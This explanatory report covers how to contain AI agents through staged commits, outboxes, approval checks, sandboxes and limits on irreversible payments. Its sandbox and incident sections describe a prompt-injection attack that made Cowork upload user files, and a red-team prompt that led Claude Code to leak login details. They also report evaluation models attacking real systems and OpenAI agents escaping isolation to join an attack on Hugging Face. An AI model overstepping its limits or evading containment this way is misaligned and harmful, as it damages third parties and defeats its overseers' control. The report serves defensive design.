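Most people already use something like this when they leave an email as a draft. A delayed send looks similar, but the message goes out unless somebody stops it. Gmail's brief "Undo" option works this way, and Outlook can hold every message in the Outbox folder for a time the user chooses, according to Microsoft.

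Programmers use Git branches to hold back changes for review. A developer or an agent makes changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the main version. Colleagues can read and test the changes, which don't affect the program's users until somebody merges the branch.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, applies the same idea to agents that run unattended. Its *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that can read a project but only request changes to it. After the agent exits, fixed checks remove any kind of request the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and strip out secrets and unwanted links. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a separate job with permission to write then carries out the requests. An author who doesn't yet trust a new workflow can use the preview described in *Staged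 Mode*, which lets the agent do all its work but only lists what the agent would have created.

### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

GitHub's design holds back everything until the agent has finished, which is simple but doesn't work for some tasks. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the email shouldn't go out. But if the software held back the reservations too, the agent wouldn't know whether the hotel had a room.

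Atomix puts a small program called an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter labels the tool's effects, and the label determines what happens to them.

| Effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Refundable booking | Runs at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs a compensation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |
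| Irreversible | Sending an email | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |

Atomix groups the effects that belong together into a transaction, which goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls its tools. Atomix runs or holds each effect, and records what data the agent has read and what it may change.
2. Once every call has returned, the software that coordinates the agents "seals" the transaction, which means declaring that it is complete. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
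3. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same data to finish.
4. It checks whether the data the agent read has changed in the meantime. If so, it aborts the transaction so that the agent can try again with the new data.
5. It runs any extra check that the developer has supplied.
6. It releases the effects it was holding and treats the reversible ones as final.

Sealing comes before the other checks because Atomix can't determine whether an email is safe to release until it has identified everything the email depends on.

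The third step is the commit rule. Atomix numbers the agents' steps in the order they start, and a transaction T takes the highest number among its steps, e(T). Each resource r, such as an order, has a marker called its frontier. The coordinating software moves the frontier up to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has ended. T can commit only if:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change

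Suppose one agent is cancelling an order in transaction 7 while another is changing the order's delivery address in transaction 8. The second agent can work out the new address, but transaction 8 can't commit until transaction 7 has ended. If the cancellation succeeds, Atomix aborts transaction 8 because the order it was based on has changed. If the cancellation fails, transaction 8 can go ahead. An agent working on a different order doesn't have to wait for either transaction, as it would if one lock covered the whole system.

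When Atomix aborts, it works through the effects from latest to earliest. In the holiday example, it cancels the reservations it has already made and discards the email. These cancellations have the same weaknesses as the compensations in a saga.

### What Atomix prevented in tests

Mohammadi and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. With Atomix, GPT-4.1 completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly, leaving no duplicate or half-finished effects. With six other methods, it completed between 0% and 7% cleanly. But with restoring a checkpoint and rerunning the steps, it completed 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the Atomix result. They chose the fault rate as a stress test, not as an estimate of how often real tools fail.

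Atomix did much better than checkpoints when the agent had an email to send. In 500 trials, something happened that should have stopped the email, such as a later tool failing or the data changing.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Compensate afterwards, as in a saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email labelled wrongly | 300 |

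Atomix sent none of the bad emails and, like every other method, released all 500 that should have gone out. Two older methods did the same, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for a typical Atomix adapter.

Atomix protects against an irreversible effect only if a developer has labelled it irreversible (see the last row of the table), and some effects are easy to miss. For example, the shop's order system might automatically email the customer whenever an order's status changes. A developer who noticed only the database change would label it reversible, and Atomix would let it run immediately.

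One remedy is to check what an action actually did. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an action in a controlled environment, collects the lasting changes it makes, and compares them with what the application approved. An approved database update that also produced an unapproved notification would fail the comparison. In tests on 206 business tasks, the system let through every correct run and stopped every incorrect commit tested. But it has to contain the notification before it can inspect it, so it can't help with a service that sends messages from its own computers.

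Atomix also doesn't check whether an effect makes sense. It can determine that it is time to send an email, but not whether the email is any good. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 transactions that followed the timing rules but had invalid content, and it committed all of them. When they added a content check, it committed none.

### Checking the whole task with Cordon

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) focus on that second decision. They argue that a reviewer who sees one tool call at a time can miss a problem that arises from several. In their example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them, writes a note, and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

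Cordon runs the task in "shadow state", a private version of the user's files. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a file again, but the real files don't change. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, whether anyone has approved it, and which earlier results it came from. Cordon can use the list of earlier results to trace the Slack message back to the logs, even if the summary no longer contains the exact text of the key.

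When the task ends, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and these connections together. For example, it won't release anything derived from a secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages; otherwise it discards both. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it had permission to use, so a sandbox could have allowed it. Cordon detected that the command would delete more files than its policy permitted, and none of the real files were deleted.

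Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, and it stopped the harmful effect in all of them. An agent with no protection caused the harmful effect in every task. Versions of existing defences, such as prompt filters and sandbox rules, stopped it in time in 14 tasks, noticed it afterwards in five, and missed it in 26.

The comparison is probably too favourable to Cordon. The researchers built the tasks themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, including hidden changes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. The other defences were adaptations written for the experiment, not the original products. The test shows that checking a whole task can catch errors that single-step checks miss, but a 100% success rate on such tasks is little evidence that Cordon would catch mistakes nobody thought of when writing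 the rules.

All 45 tasks were risky, so they also can't be used to measure how often Cordon would block something harmless. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% for both on Terminal-Bench). This is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence that Cordon rarely blocks harmless actions.

The cost depended on what happened when Cordon asked for approval.

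| Version | Average time per task | Approval requests in 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 0 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 s | 45 |
| Cordon, every request rejected | 23.64 s | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed answers | 31.12 s | 40 |

Rejection saved time because it ended dangerous tasks before the agent had finished them. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, all three versions of Cordon were about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent, again partly because they cut bad tasks short. A user whose agent mostly does harmless work shouldn't expect Cordon to speed it up. Cordon's own work took up 22–23% of the running time, also excluding the waiting.

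Cordon needed at most one approval per task on average, far fewer than one for every tool call. But the experiment fixed the answers in advance, so it doesn't show whether a person would have made the right choice.

### When the agent needs the real answer

An agent that sends an email through Atomix gets a placeholder reply that the message is queued. This is fine if the email is the last step, but it causes trouble if a later step depends on what happens when the email goes out.

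Sometimes the agent only needs to refer to a result. For example, it may request a new issue (an entry in a project's task list) and need to mention that issue's number in another one. GitHub creates issues only after the agent has finished, so the number doesn't exist yet. The agent can use a temporary label, which GitHub replaces with the real number at release. The shop could handle invoice numbers the same way.

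A label doesn't help if the agent has to react to the result. The shop's agent might try to pay a supplier, then send a receipt if the payment succeeds or ask for new bank details if the bank rejects it. It can't choose between these until the bank has responded. The software consultancy SSW advises users of GitHub's system to split such tasks into separate workflows, so that the second begins after the first has released its effects. That works, but the first workflow's effects are then final before anybody can see the second's.

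Atomix avoids some of this by running reversible actions immediately, so the agent gets the hotel's real confirmation. In general, the longer the software holds effects back, the more the agent has to guess their results. The agent may also mistake a placeholder for success and tell the owner that it has paid the supplier when the payment is still waiting. The placeholder should therefore make clear that nothing has been sent yet.

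### When something changes before release

A staged effect that was correct when the agent prepared it can become wrong before the software releases it. If the agent drafts a reminder about an unpaid invoice at noon and the customer pays at two, the reminder is already out of date when the owner approves it at three. The longer the owner takes to review an effect, the more likely this is to happen.

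The software can check for changes just before release, but not every change matters. If the customer has only updated their phone number, the reminder is still correct. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. They scripted a change to happen between the agent's decision and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless. With no check, 45.5% of all the actions were unsafe. The table shows the results for three checks.

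| Check just before the action | Unsafe actions in the main test | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Extra hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The third check looks perfect in every column except the last, which shows five hazards that Zheng and colleagues added. The check's list of conditions didn't cover these hazards, such as an approval that had expired, and it missed all five. The cruder checks caught three of them because the record had changed, even though nobody had anticipated why that change might be a problem. They missed the other two because the relevant change was in a different table.

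An obvious condition for sending the reminder is that the invoice is still unpaid. This would stop the email to the customer who paid and allow the one to the customer with a new phone number. But it would also allow a reminder to a customer who had just disputed the bill, unless somebody had thought to add a condition for disputes. A list of conditions seems good enough for a reminder. For a large payment, it may be better to stop whenever the record has changed and accept some false alarms.

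The check and the action must also happen as a single step, because otherwise something could change between them. In one experiment, an agent deleted a file just as another program started to use it. When the two operations overlapped, the file disappeared in all 100 trials, even with "nobody is using this file" added to the conditions. The errors stopped only when both programs had to lock the file's record before going ahead.

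If a check blocks an action, the agent should learn why. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the record had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy, the agents tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value. The agents were small open models, and stronger ones might do better with the vague message, but a clear explanation adds almost no overhead.

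Permission can change too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a new version of a program for release, after which the owner withdraws approval. The program hasn't changed, so a check for changes to it passes. In coding tasks with this design, such a check let through all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while a check that also confirmed the approval at the moment of release let through none.

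This problem has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for three agent products, describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five it remained valid after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

Software can also mix up approvals. Suppose the owner approves a first draft of an email, approves a revised draft, and then withdraws the second approval. Software that checked separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current draft would find both and send the revised email, even though no valid approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet all the conditions.

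### Who performs the check

A program can do the check if somebody can write down what a good result looks like. GitHub's software can count pull requests, and the shop's software could compare the amounts in an email with the ledger. These checks need no human attention, and their accuracy doesn't drop after fifty messages. But a program can't easily detect that an email is rude, or that the owner never wanted to contact these customers.

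If a person does the check, the software must release only what that person approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with a digital fingerprint of the exact item the person reviewed. If the item changes afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software refuses to release it. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one pull request and merging another. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't improve the reviewer's decision.

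Reviewers could also save time by reusing earlier decisions or letting rules handle easy cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on records of past reviews. Reusing decisions on identical cases would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews of pull requests by agents. Adding a rule that approved documentation-only changes raised this to 8.5%, and the automatic decision differed from the original reviewer's in about 1% of the cases that skipped review.

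A similar rule for machine translations did badly. It skipped review for short passages that looked low-risk and passed some automatic checks, but for roughly 63% of the extra passages it exempted, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's decision. Many of these differences may have been matters of taste, since people often edited the translations to make them read better. But the rule's developers had clearly misjudged which passages needed no attention, and a shop owner could just as easily misjudge which emails are routine.

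### Twenty customer emails

Suppose the shop's agent writes emails to remind twenty customers about unpaid invoices. One email gives the wrong amount, and another is addressed to a different customer with a similar name. A third customer will pay while the emails are waiting to be sent.

If the agent asks before sending each of the twenty emails, it stops twenty times. Hossain and colleagues measured 16.3 seconds per decision for an ordinary prompt, so the owner would spend about five and a half minutes answering.

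With a staged commit, the agent writes all twenty emails and puts them in an outbox. A program compares each one with the shop's records, finds the wrong amount and the wrong address, and sends those two emails back to the agent to correct. The owner then sees a list with the recipient, amount and due date for each email, and can open any of them to read it. She approves the list once. Just before sending each email, the software checks again whether the customer still owes the money, and drops the one to the customer who has paid.

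The owner now confirms once at the end instead of twenty times, and she can see patterns that single prompts would hide. If she meant to remind only customers who were at least a month late, she will see from the column of due dates that the agent misunderstood. The automatic checks would have missed this because every email is accurate.

Reviewing the emails together may save less time than it appears to. Reading all twenty carefully could take the owner as long as answering twenty prompts, and if she doesn't read them carefully, one click releases everything. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped more unsafe requests when the prompt explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, which is some reason to think people judge better when they see the steps together. But neither Mohammadi and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people judge a batch of finished work better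 than a series of requests.

The owner might instead delay the emails so that they go out unless she objects in time. She would not have to answer, but if she were busy that afternoon, the emails would go out unchecked. That may be acceptable for reminders she has sent many times before, but it would be better to wait for her approval for the first batch from a new agent.

Release can also fail partway. If the email service stops working after the twelfth message, the remaining customers don't get their reminders. Atomix can't prevent this, because ordinary email services offer no way to send either all of a batch or none of it. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which messages were sent and which failed. The owner needs that report before anyone tries again.

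All of this assumes that the agent can't send email any other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's login details. An agent that finds the password to the shop's email account could send the reminders directly from a script, and they would never appear in the outbox for the owner to check.

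## Running the agent inside a sandbox

A sandbox can stop an agent from bypassing the outbox. If the operating system lets the agent's scripts connect only to the accounting service, a script that has the email password still can't reach the email service, so the reminders have to wait for the owner's approval.

### Setting the boundary once

With a sandbox, the owner decides beforehand which folders the agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can contact. The operating system blocks any command that tries to go beyond those limits, and the agent's software may then ask the owner to make an exception.

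In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands. Anthropic's documentation describes an "auto-allow" mode, in which most sandboxed commands run without confirmation. The list of permitted internet domains starts empty, so Claude Code usually prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. The user can allow that domain for the session or permanently. A few sandboxed commands still require confirmation, such as those that try to delete critical folders.

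According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, when a command in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, needs more access than the sandbox allows, it triggers a "sandbox expansion request". The request lists the folders or network access the command needs, and approval covers only that run. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows the network destinations it expects, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

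These questions are still confirmations, and a tired user can approve a bad request. Claude Code also lets the agent retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, normally after the user or a classifier approves. But a standing rule that allows the command also covers the retry, so the user may not be asked. A user who once chose to always allow a program probably didn't mean to exempt it from the sandbox. Users can turn the retry off.

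### What the 84% figure measures

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Like the 93% approval rate, this figure doesn't measure harm. We can't tell from it how many of the commands that users would have refused now run inside the sandbox, what damage they do there, or whether people read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully.

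Sandboxing may eliminate fewer confirmation requests in other settings. Anthropic's staff presumably used Claude Code mostly for programming, where much of the work stays in one folder. The shop's agent does much of its work on outside services, so more of its actions would cross the sandbox boundary.

### How the computer enforces the boundary

Suppose the shop's downloaded script does total the month's invoices, but its author has hidden extra commands in it. The script tries to add itself to a startup file so that it runs whenever the owner opens a command window. It also looks for saved passwords and tries to send them, with the customer list, to an unknown server. Because of an ordinary bug, it also overwrites the accounts spreadsheet with blanks.

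**File rules** limit which files a sandboxed command can read and change. Claude Code enforces them with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool. By default, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user adds. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. The script therefore can't change the startup file in the owner's home folder. But it can read nearly the whole computer, including password files, unless the user has denied access to them. It can also erase the spreadsheet's contents, because the spreadsheet is in the project folder.

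Some files stay protected even in the project folder. Claude Code loads its settings from there, and a command that could edit them could gain more access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection in Codex, which makes its settings folder and the project's Git records read-only.

**A system-call filter** blocks certain kinds of system call, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like open a file or make a connection. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how Codex on Linux used a filter called seccomp to block network connections. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that stops commands from contacting other programs on the same computer, since those programs may run outside the sandbox. If the script could send commands to Docker, a program that runs containers,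 it could use Docker to open the owner's files.

A network proxy is a program that passes on internet traffic and can refuse some of it. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct network connection and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination's name against a list of permitted ones. If a command tries to contact a server that isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection or Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it.

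By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish an invoice from the owner's passwords in a message to a permitted address. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, and that a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

**Containers and virtual machines** put the agent in a separate environment. A container has its own files and running programs but shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the script out. Google describes gVisor as the strongest isolation in Gemini CLI, because it handles a container's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. In either environment, the script would find the owner's passwords only if somebody had put them there. It would still blank the spreadsheet if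 the shop's folder were shared with the environment.

Products differ in which of these limits they apply by default.

| Product | Sandbox at the start | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Project and temporary folders | No domains until somebody permits them |
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
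| Gemini CLI on a Mac | Off until the user turns it on | Project folder | Open |

Limiting which files the script can change doesn't stop it from leaking data. Gemini CLI's default profile for Macs, for example, prevents the script from changing files elsewhere on the computer but lets it read widely and send what it finds to anyone. Stricter profiles are available.

Network limits aren't enough on their own either. If the script could write anywhere, it could add itself to the startup file. The next time the owner opened a command window, the script would run outside the sandbox with full internet access.

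If a sandbox component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. An administrator can configure Claude Code not to start when the sandbox is unavailable, which would be safer for anyone who has given up confirmation prompts because of the sandbox.

### The weaknesses Anthropic found

Anthropic's May 2026 account of containment describes three designs for different users. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code uses the operating system's sandbox on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine.

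Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because its users often can't judge a shell command, and so shouldn't have to approve exceptions. This would suit the shop owner. The virtual machine can access the folder she selects but not the rest of her files, and her login details stay outside it. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out and kept only code execution inside.

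Cowork's sandbox has to let the agent contact Anthropic's servers, which also accept file uploads. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was permitted. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. It fixed the flaw by making the proxy check which session each request belongs to.

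Anthropic concluded that permitting a network address means permitting everything a program can do there. If the owner permits her accounting service so that the agent can read invoices, she may also have permitted it to delete them.

Three other flaws in Claude Code let commands in a project's settings run as the program started, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before running them.

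In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send login details to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had little basis for flagging the request because it came from the user. Anthropic argues that only file and network limits would have stopped the attack. This is a good reason to prefer sandboxes to confirmation prompts, since the deceived employee might well have approved each step.

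Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring, so even when a sandbox limits damage, people may take longer to discover it.

### Confinement without reversal

None of these designs restores the spreadsheet that the script blanked. In Gemini CLI, the container works on the user's real project folder, so a file the agent deletes inside the container is also deleted outside it. Cowork can share a folder in a mode that forbids deletion, which helps, but a script with write access could still empty a file.

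A sandbox also can't take back data the agent has already sent. If the agent uploads the wrong customer's records to the accounting service, the proxy allows it because the address is permitted, and the records end up on another company's computers. The owner still needs a checkpoint for the spreadsheet, which Hermes wouldn't take if the commands ran in a container, and a way to compensate for the upload.

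### Disposable copies

Giving the agent a copy of its files makes confinement work more like undo. If the result is bad, the owner deletes the copy, and the original is unchanged.

Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes a service that runs agents in sandboxes. A developer can request a new Linux sandbox for each task and have the service copy in a software project, files from cloud storage, or a piece of text. The developer can also reuse an old sandbox with all its files and installed programs, which saves time but also keeps any damage from the last task. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes sandboxes that also keep their files between turns and let developers specify which internet addresses an agent can reach.

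For the shop, the software would copy the spreadsheet and the script into a new sandbox without network access. If the script blanked the copy, the owner would lose only the time it took to run. But a copy of the customer list is as sensitive as the original, so blocking network access matters as much as working on a copy. She couldn't test bank transactions this way, because she can't copy the bank's systems.

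### Trying several plans and keeping one

An agent can also try different plans in separate copies. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose a "branch context" for this, which has three stages:

1. **Fork.** The software makes the original folder read-only and creates several branches, which all start with the same files.
2. **Explore.** The agent tries one plan in each branch. When it changes a file, the software copies that file into the branch and leaves the original alone. When it deletes one, the software leaves a marker so that the file doesn't reappear from the original folder.
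3. **Commit.** The first branch to succeed, for example by passing a test, applies its changes to the original folder. The software then invalidates the other branches, because they started from files that are now out of date. A branch that fails can discard its changes without affecting the rest.

Branches can have branches of their own, each of which commits to the one above it.

Suppose the shop's accounts are off by $85. The agent opens three branches to test whether somebody forgot to record a sale, entered a payment twice, or used the wrong exchange rate, and the software keeps whichever branch balances the accounts first. This is fast, but the agent could also balance the accounts by inventing an $85 sale, and that branch would probably finish first. Wang and Zheng's software can instead run all the branches and keep the one with the highest score, which helps only if a true explanation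 scores higher than a false one that also balances the accounts.

Making the original read-only also keeps a commit from overwriting newer work, because nobody can change the original while the agent is trying its plans. But this means the bookkeeper can't record a sale until the agent has finished.

Wang and Zheng built the file part of their design, which they call BranchFS. It created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. BranchFS read files at 19% of normal speed in its ordinary mode and 82% in a faster mode. Wang and Zheng consider this performance good enough because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. They had designed but not yet built a Linux feature for stopping the programs in losing branches.

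Discarding a branch doesn't undo what it did over the network. If all three branches email the bookkeeper to ask about the $85, she gets three emails, whichever branch commits. Wang and Zheng suggest holding such actions back until a branch commits, much as Cordon does with its outbox.

### Copying the results out

As long as the agent works on a copy, the owner can undo all its changes to files by deleting the copy. She can no longer undo everything this way once she replaces the real spreadsheet with the new one, because other programs and the bookkeeper start to rely on it. The best time for a check is therefore just before she copies the results out.

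As with other staged commits, the software should first check whether the bookkeeper has changed the real spreadsheet in the meantime. It should also copy out as little as possible, which here means the spreadsheet and not everything else the script left in the folder. A file that did no harm in the sandbox can still cause damage later, because a program the agent wrote there has the owner's full access if she runs it outside. The same may be true of a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet.

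### Isolated tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that agents in supposedly isolated tests had broken into other organisations' computers. The tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems, so the developers had left off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it.

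Everyone had relied on a boundary that didn't exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew of the error until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The earliest incident, which Anthropic found later, happened in January. Checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped expose the error sooner.

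The assumption that the models would stop if they reached the real world was also wrong. In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make this evidence clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent where the boundary is, therefore, is a poor substitute for enforcing it.

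Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had internet access by design, so its unauthorised actions weren't a failure of isolation.

Agents at OpenAI got around the boundary set for them. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and their data was missing a small share of the activity.

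According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had permission to use an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had assumed they could use it only for that. But many agents shared the service, and it had its own connection to the internet. The agents found ways to exploit it both to communicate with one another and to get online. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after it broke down, which erased the messages, but the agents were communicating through it again by 8 July.

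This is much like the flaw in Cowork, where a permitted address allowed more than anyone had intended, except that OpenAI's agents found the weakness themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

An agent that closes a shop's accounts is much less likely to attack its sandbox than a model under orders to break into something. The owner is more likely to have the problem Anthropic had, where she trusts a boundary that somebody set up wrongly. She can test for this. Anthropic's documentation recommends asking Claude Code to run commands that the sandbox should block, such as one that creates a file in the home folder, and checking that they fail. She could test the network limit the same way, using an address that isn't on her list.

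## Actions that cannot be undone

A sandbox or a disposable copy can protect the shop's files, but the agent still has to email real customers and pay real suppliers. Some of those actions cannot be undone. Others can be undone only for a few days, or only if somebody outside the shop agrees.

### How restoration fails

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration, each of which can fail on its own: a full record, the ability to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.

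Suppose the agent rewrites the product descriptions in the shop's online store, which keeps no old versions. The owner can still edit the descriptions, and no customer has visited yet, but nobody remembers the old wording. This is the easiest failure to prevent, because the software can save a copy before the agent changes anything.

A saved copy doesn't help if the owner can't use it to restore what was lost. Suppose the agent cancels the shop's membership in a supplier's discount scheme that no longer accepts new members. The owner has the full terms on file, but only the supplier can let the shop back in.

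Suppose the agent publishes next month's sale prices by mistake and removes them two minutes later. The website is back as it was, but a competitor may have seen the prices, and the owner may never find out whether one did. Software usually can't confirm that nobody read a public page, though it can confirm that a draft never left the shop's computer.

### Kinds of irreversible action

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that cannot be undone. Suppose the agent attaches the whole customer list to an email that should have contained one invoice. The recipient may agree to delete the list, but the owner can't check that they did, and they may already have copied it. The owner could make a leaked password useless by changing it, but customers can't change their home addresses so easily.

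Deleting data is irreversible only when the agent deletes the last copy. If it deletes a folder of old receipts and then runs the same command on the backup drive, only the second deletion is final. Using up something that works only once is similarly irreversible. Kang and colleagues give the example of a single-use airline certificate.

Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its physical effects. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that nobody can undo the physical harm an agent does with a robot. The shop's agent could do lasting damage even without a robot. If it turns off the freezer overnight to save electricity, the owner can turn it back on in the morning, but the ice cream will have melted.

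People also act on what an agent tells them. An agent might wrongly tell a part-time worker that she has no shift on Saturday, and she might accept work elsewhere before the owner corrects the mistake that evening. A faster correction would prevent this harm, but not the harm from the leaked customer list.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancel first and only then discover that no suitable seat exists. If the airline has already resold the old seat, the traveller has no flight.

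Changes to access and login details are a borderline case. If the agent gives an assistant access to the payroll folder, the owner can restore the original setting in seconds, but the assistant may already have copied the files. If the agent removes the owner's administrator rights, nothing leaks, but she may need the service's support staff to get them back.

Waghmare and Sufi rate all access changes as hard to recover. They acknowledge that this groups changes that are easy to reverse with changes that need a person's help. The rule is too strict for an access grant that the owner removes before anyone uses it, but it still seems a sensible default because the owner often won't know whether anyone has used it.

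### How far a payment can be reversed

If a shop's agent pays a supplier $2,140 instead of $1,240, the supplier may return the extra $900. If it doesn't, the shop's chances of recovering the money depend heavily on how the agent paid.

Credit card companies have a process for disputing purchases, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Chan and colleagues note that US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent charges. The shop may have a weaker case, because it is a business and its own agent made the mistake. Disputing the charge also doesn't guarantee a refund.

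Most ordinary bank transfers in the United States go through the ACH network, whose rules come from an organisation called Nacha. A reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of the payment's settlement. Nacha's *End User Briefing Reversals* (2021) limits reversals to listed errors, such as a wrong amount. A payer can't reverse a payment because they changed their mind or lack the money. The reversal must also match the original payment, so a shop that sent $2,140 instead of $1,240 would have to try to take back the full $2,140 and then pay the correct amount.

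Even a valid reversal may fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank doesn't have to process it, and may send it back if the supplier's account doesn't hold enough money. The shop's bank can also ask the receiving bank to return the payment. According to Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), the receiving bank has had to report the status of such a request within 10 banking days since April 2025, though this rule doesn't require it to return the money.

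Instant payments are much harder to reverse. The Paypers' *US Faster Payments Council issues instant payments fraud guidance* reports that the usual procedures for cards and ACH transfers mostly don't apply to them. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?* says that payments through the US instant payment networks FedNow and Real-Time Payments are final. If the agent gets the account number wrong, the shop may not recover the money.

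Cryptocurrency payments are typically irreversible, and the FTC warns that they usually come with no legal protection. The payer generally has to rely on the recipient to send the money back.

An owner can make her agent's payment mistakes easier to undo by limiting it to a card and ordinary bank transfers. She then has at least some chance of reversing a wrong payment without relying on the supplier's goodwill, though some payments will arrive later or cost more in fees.

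### Rating tools from R0 to R4

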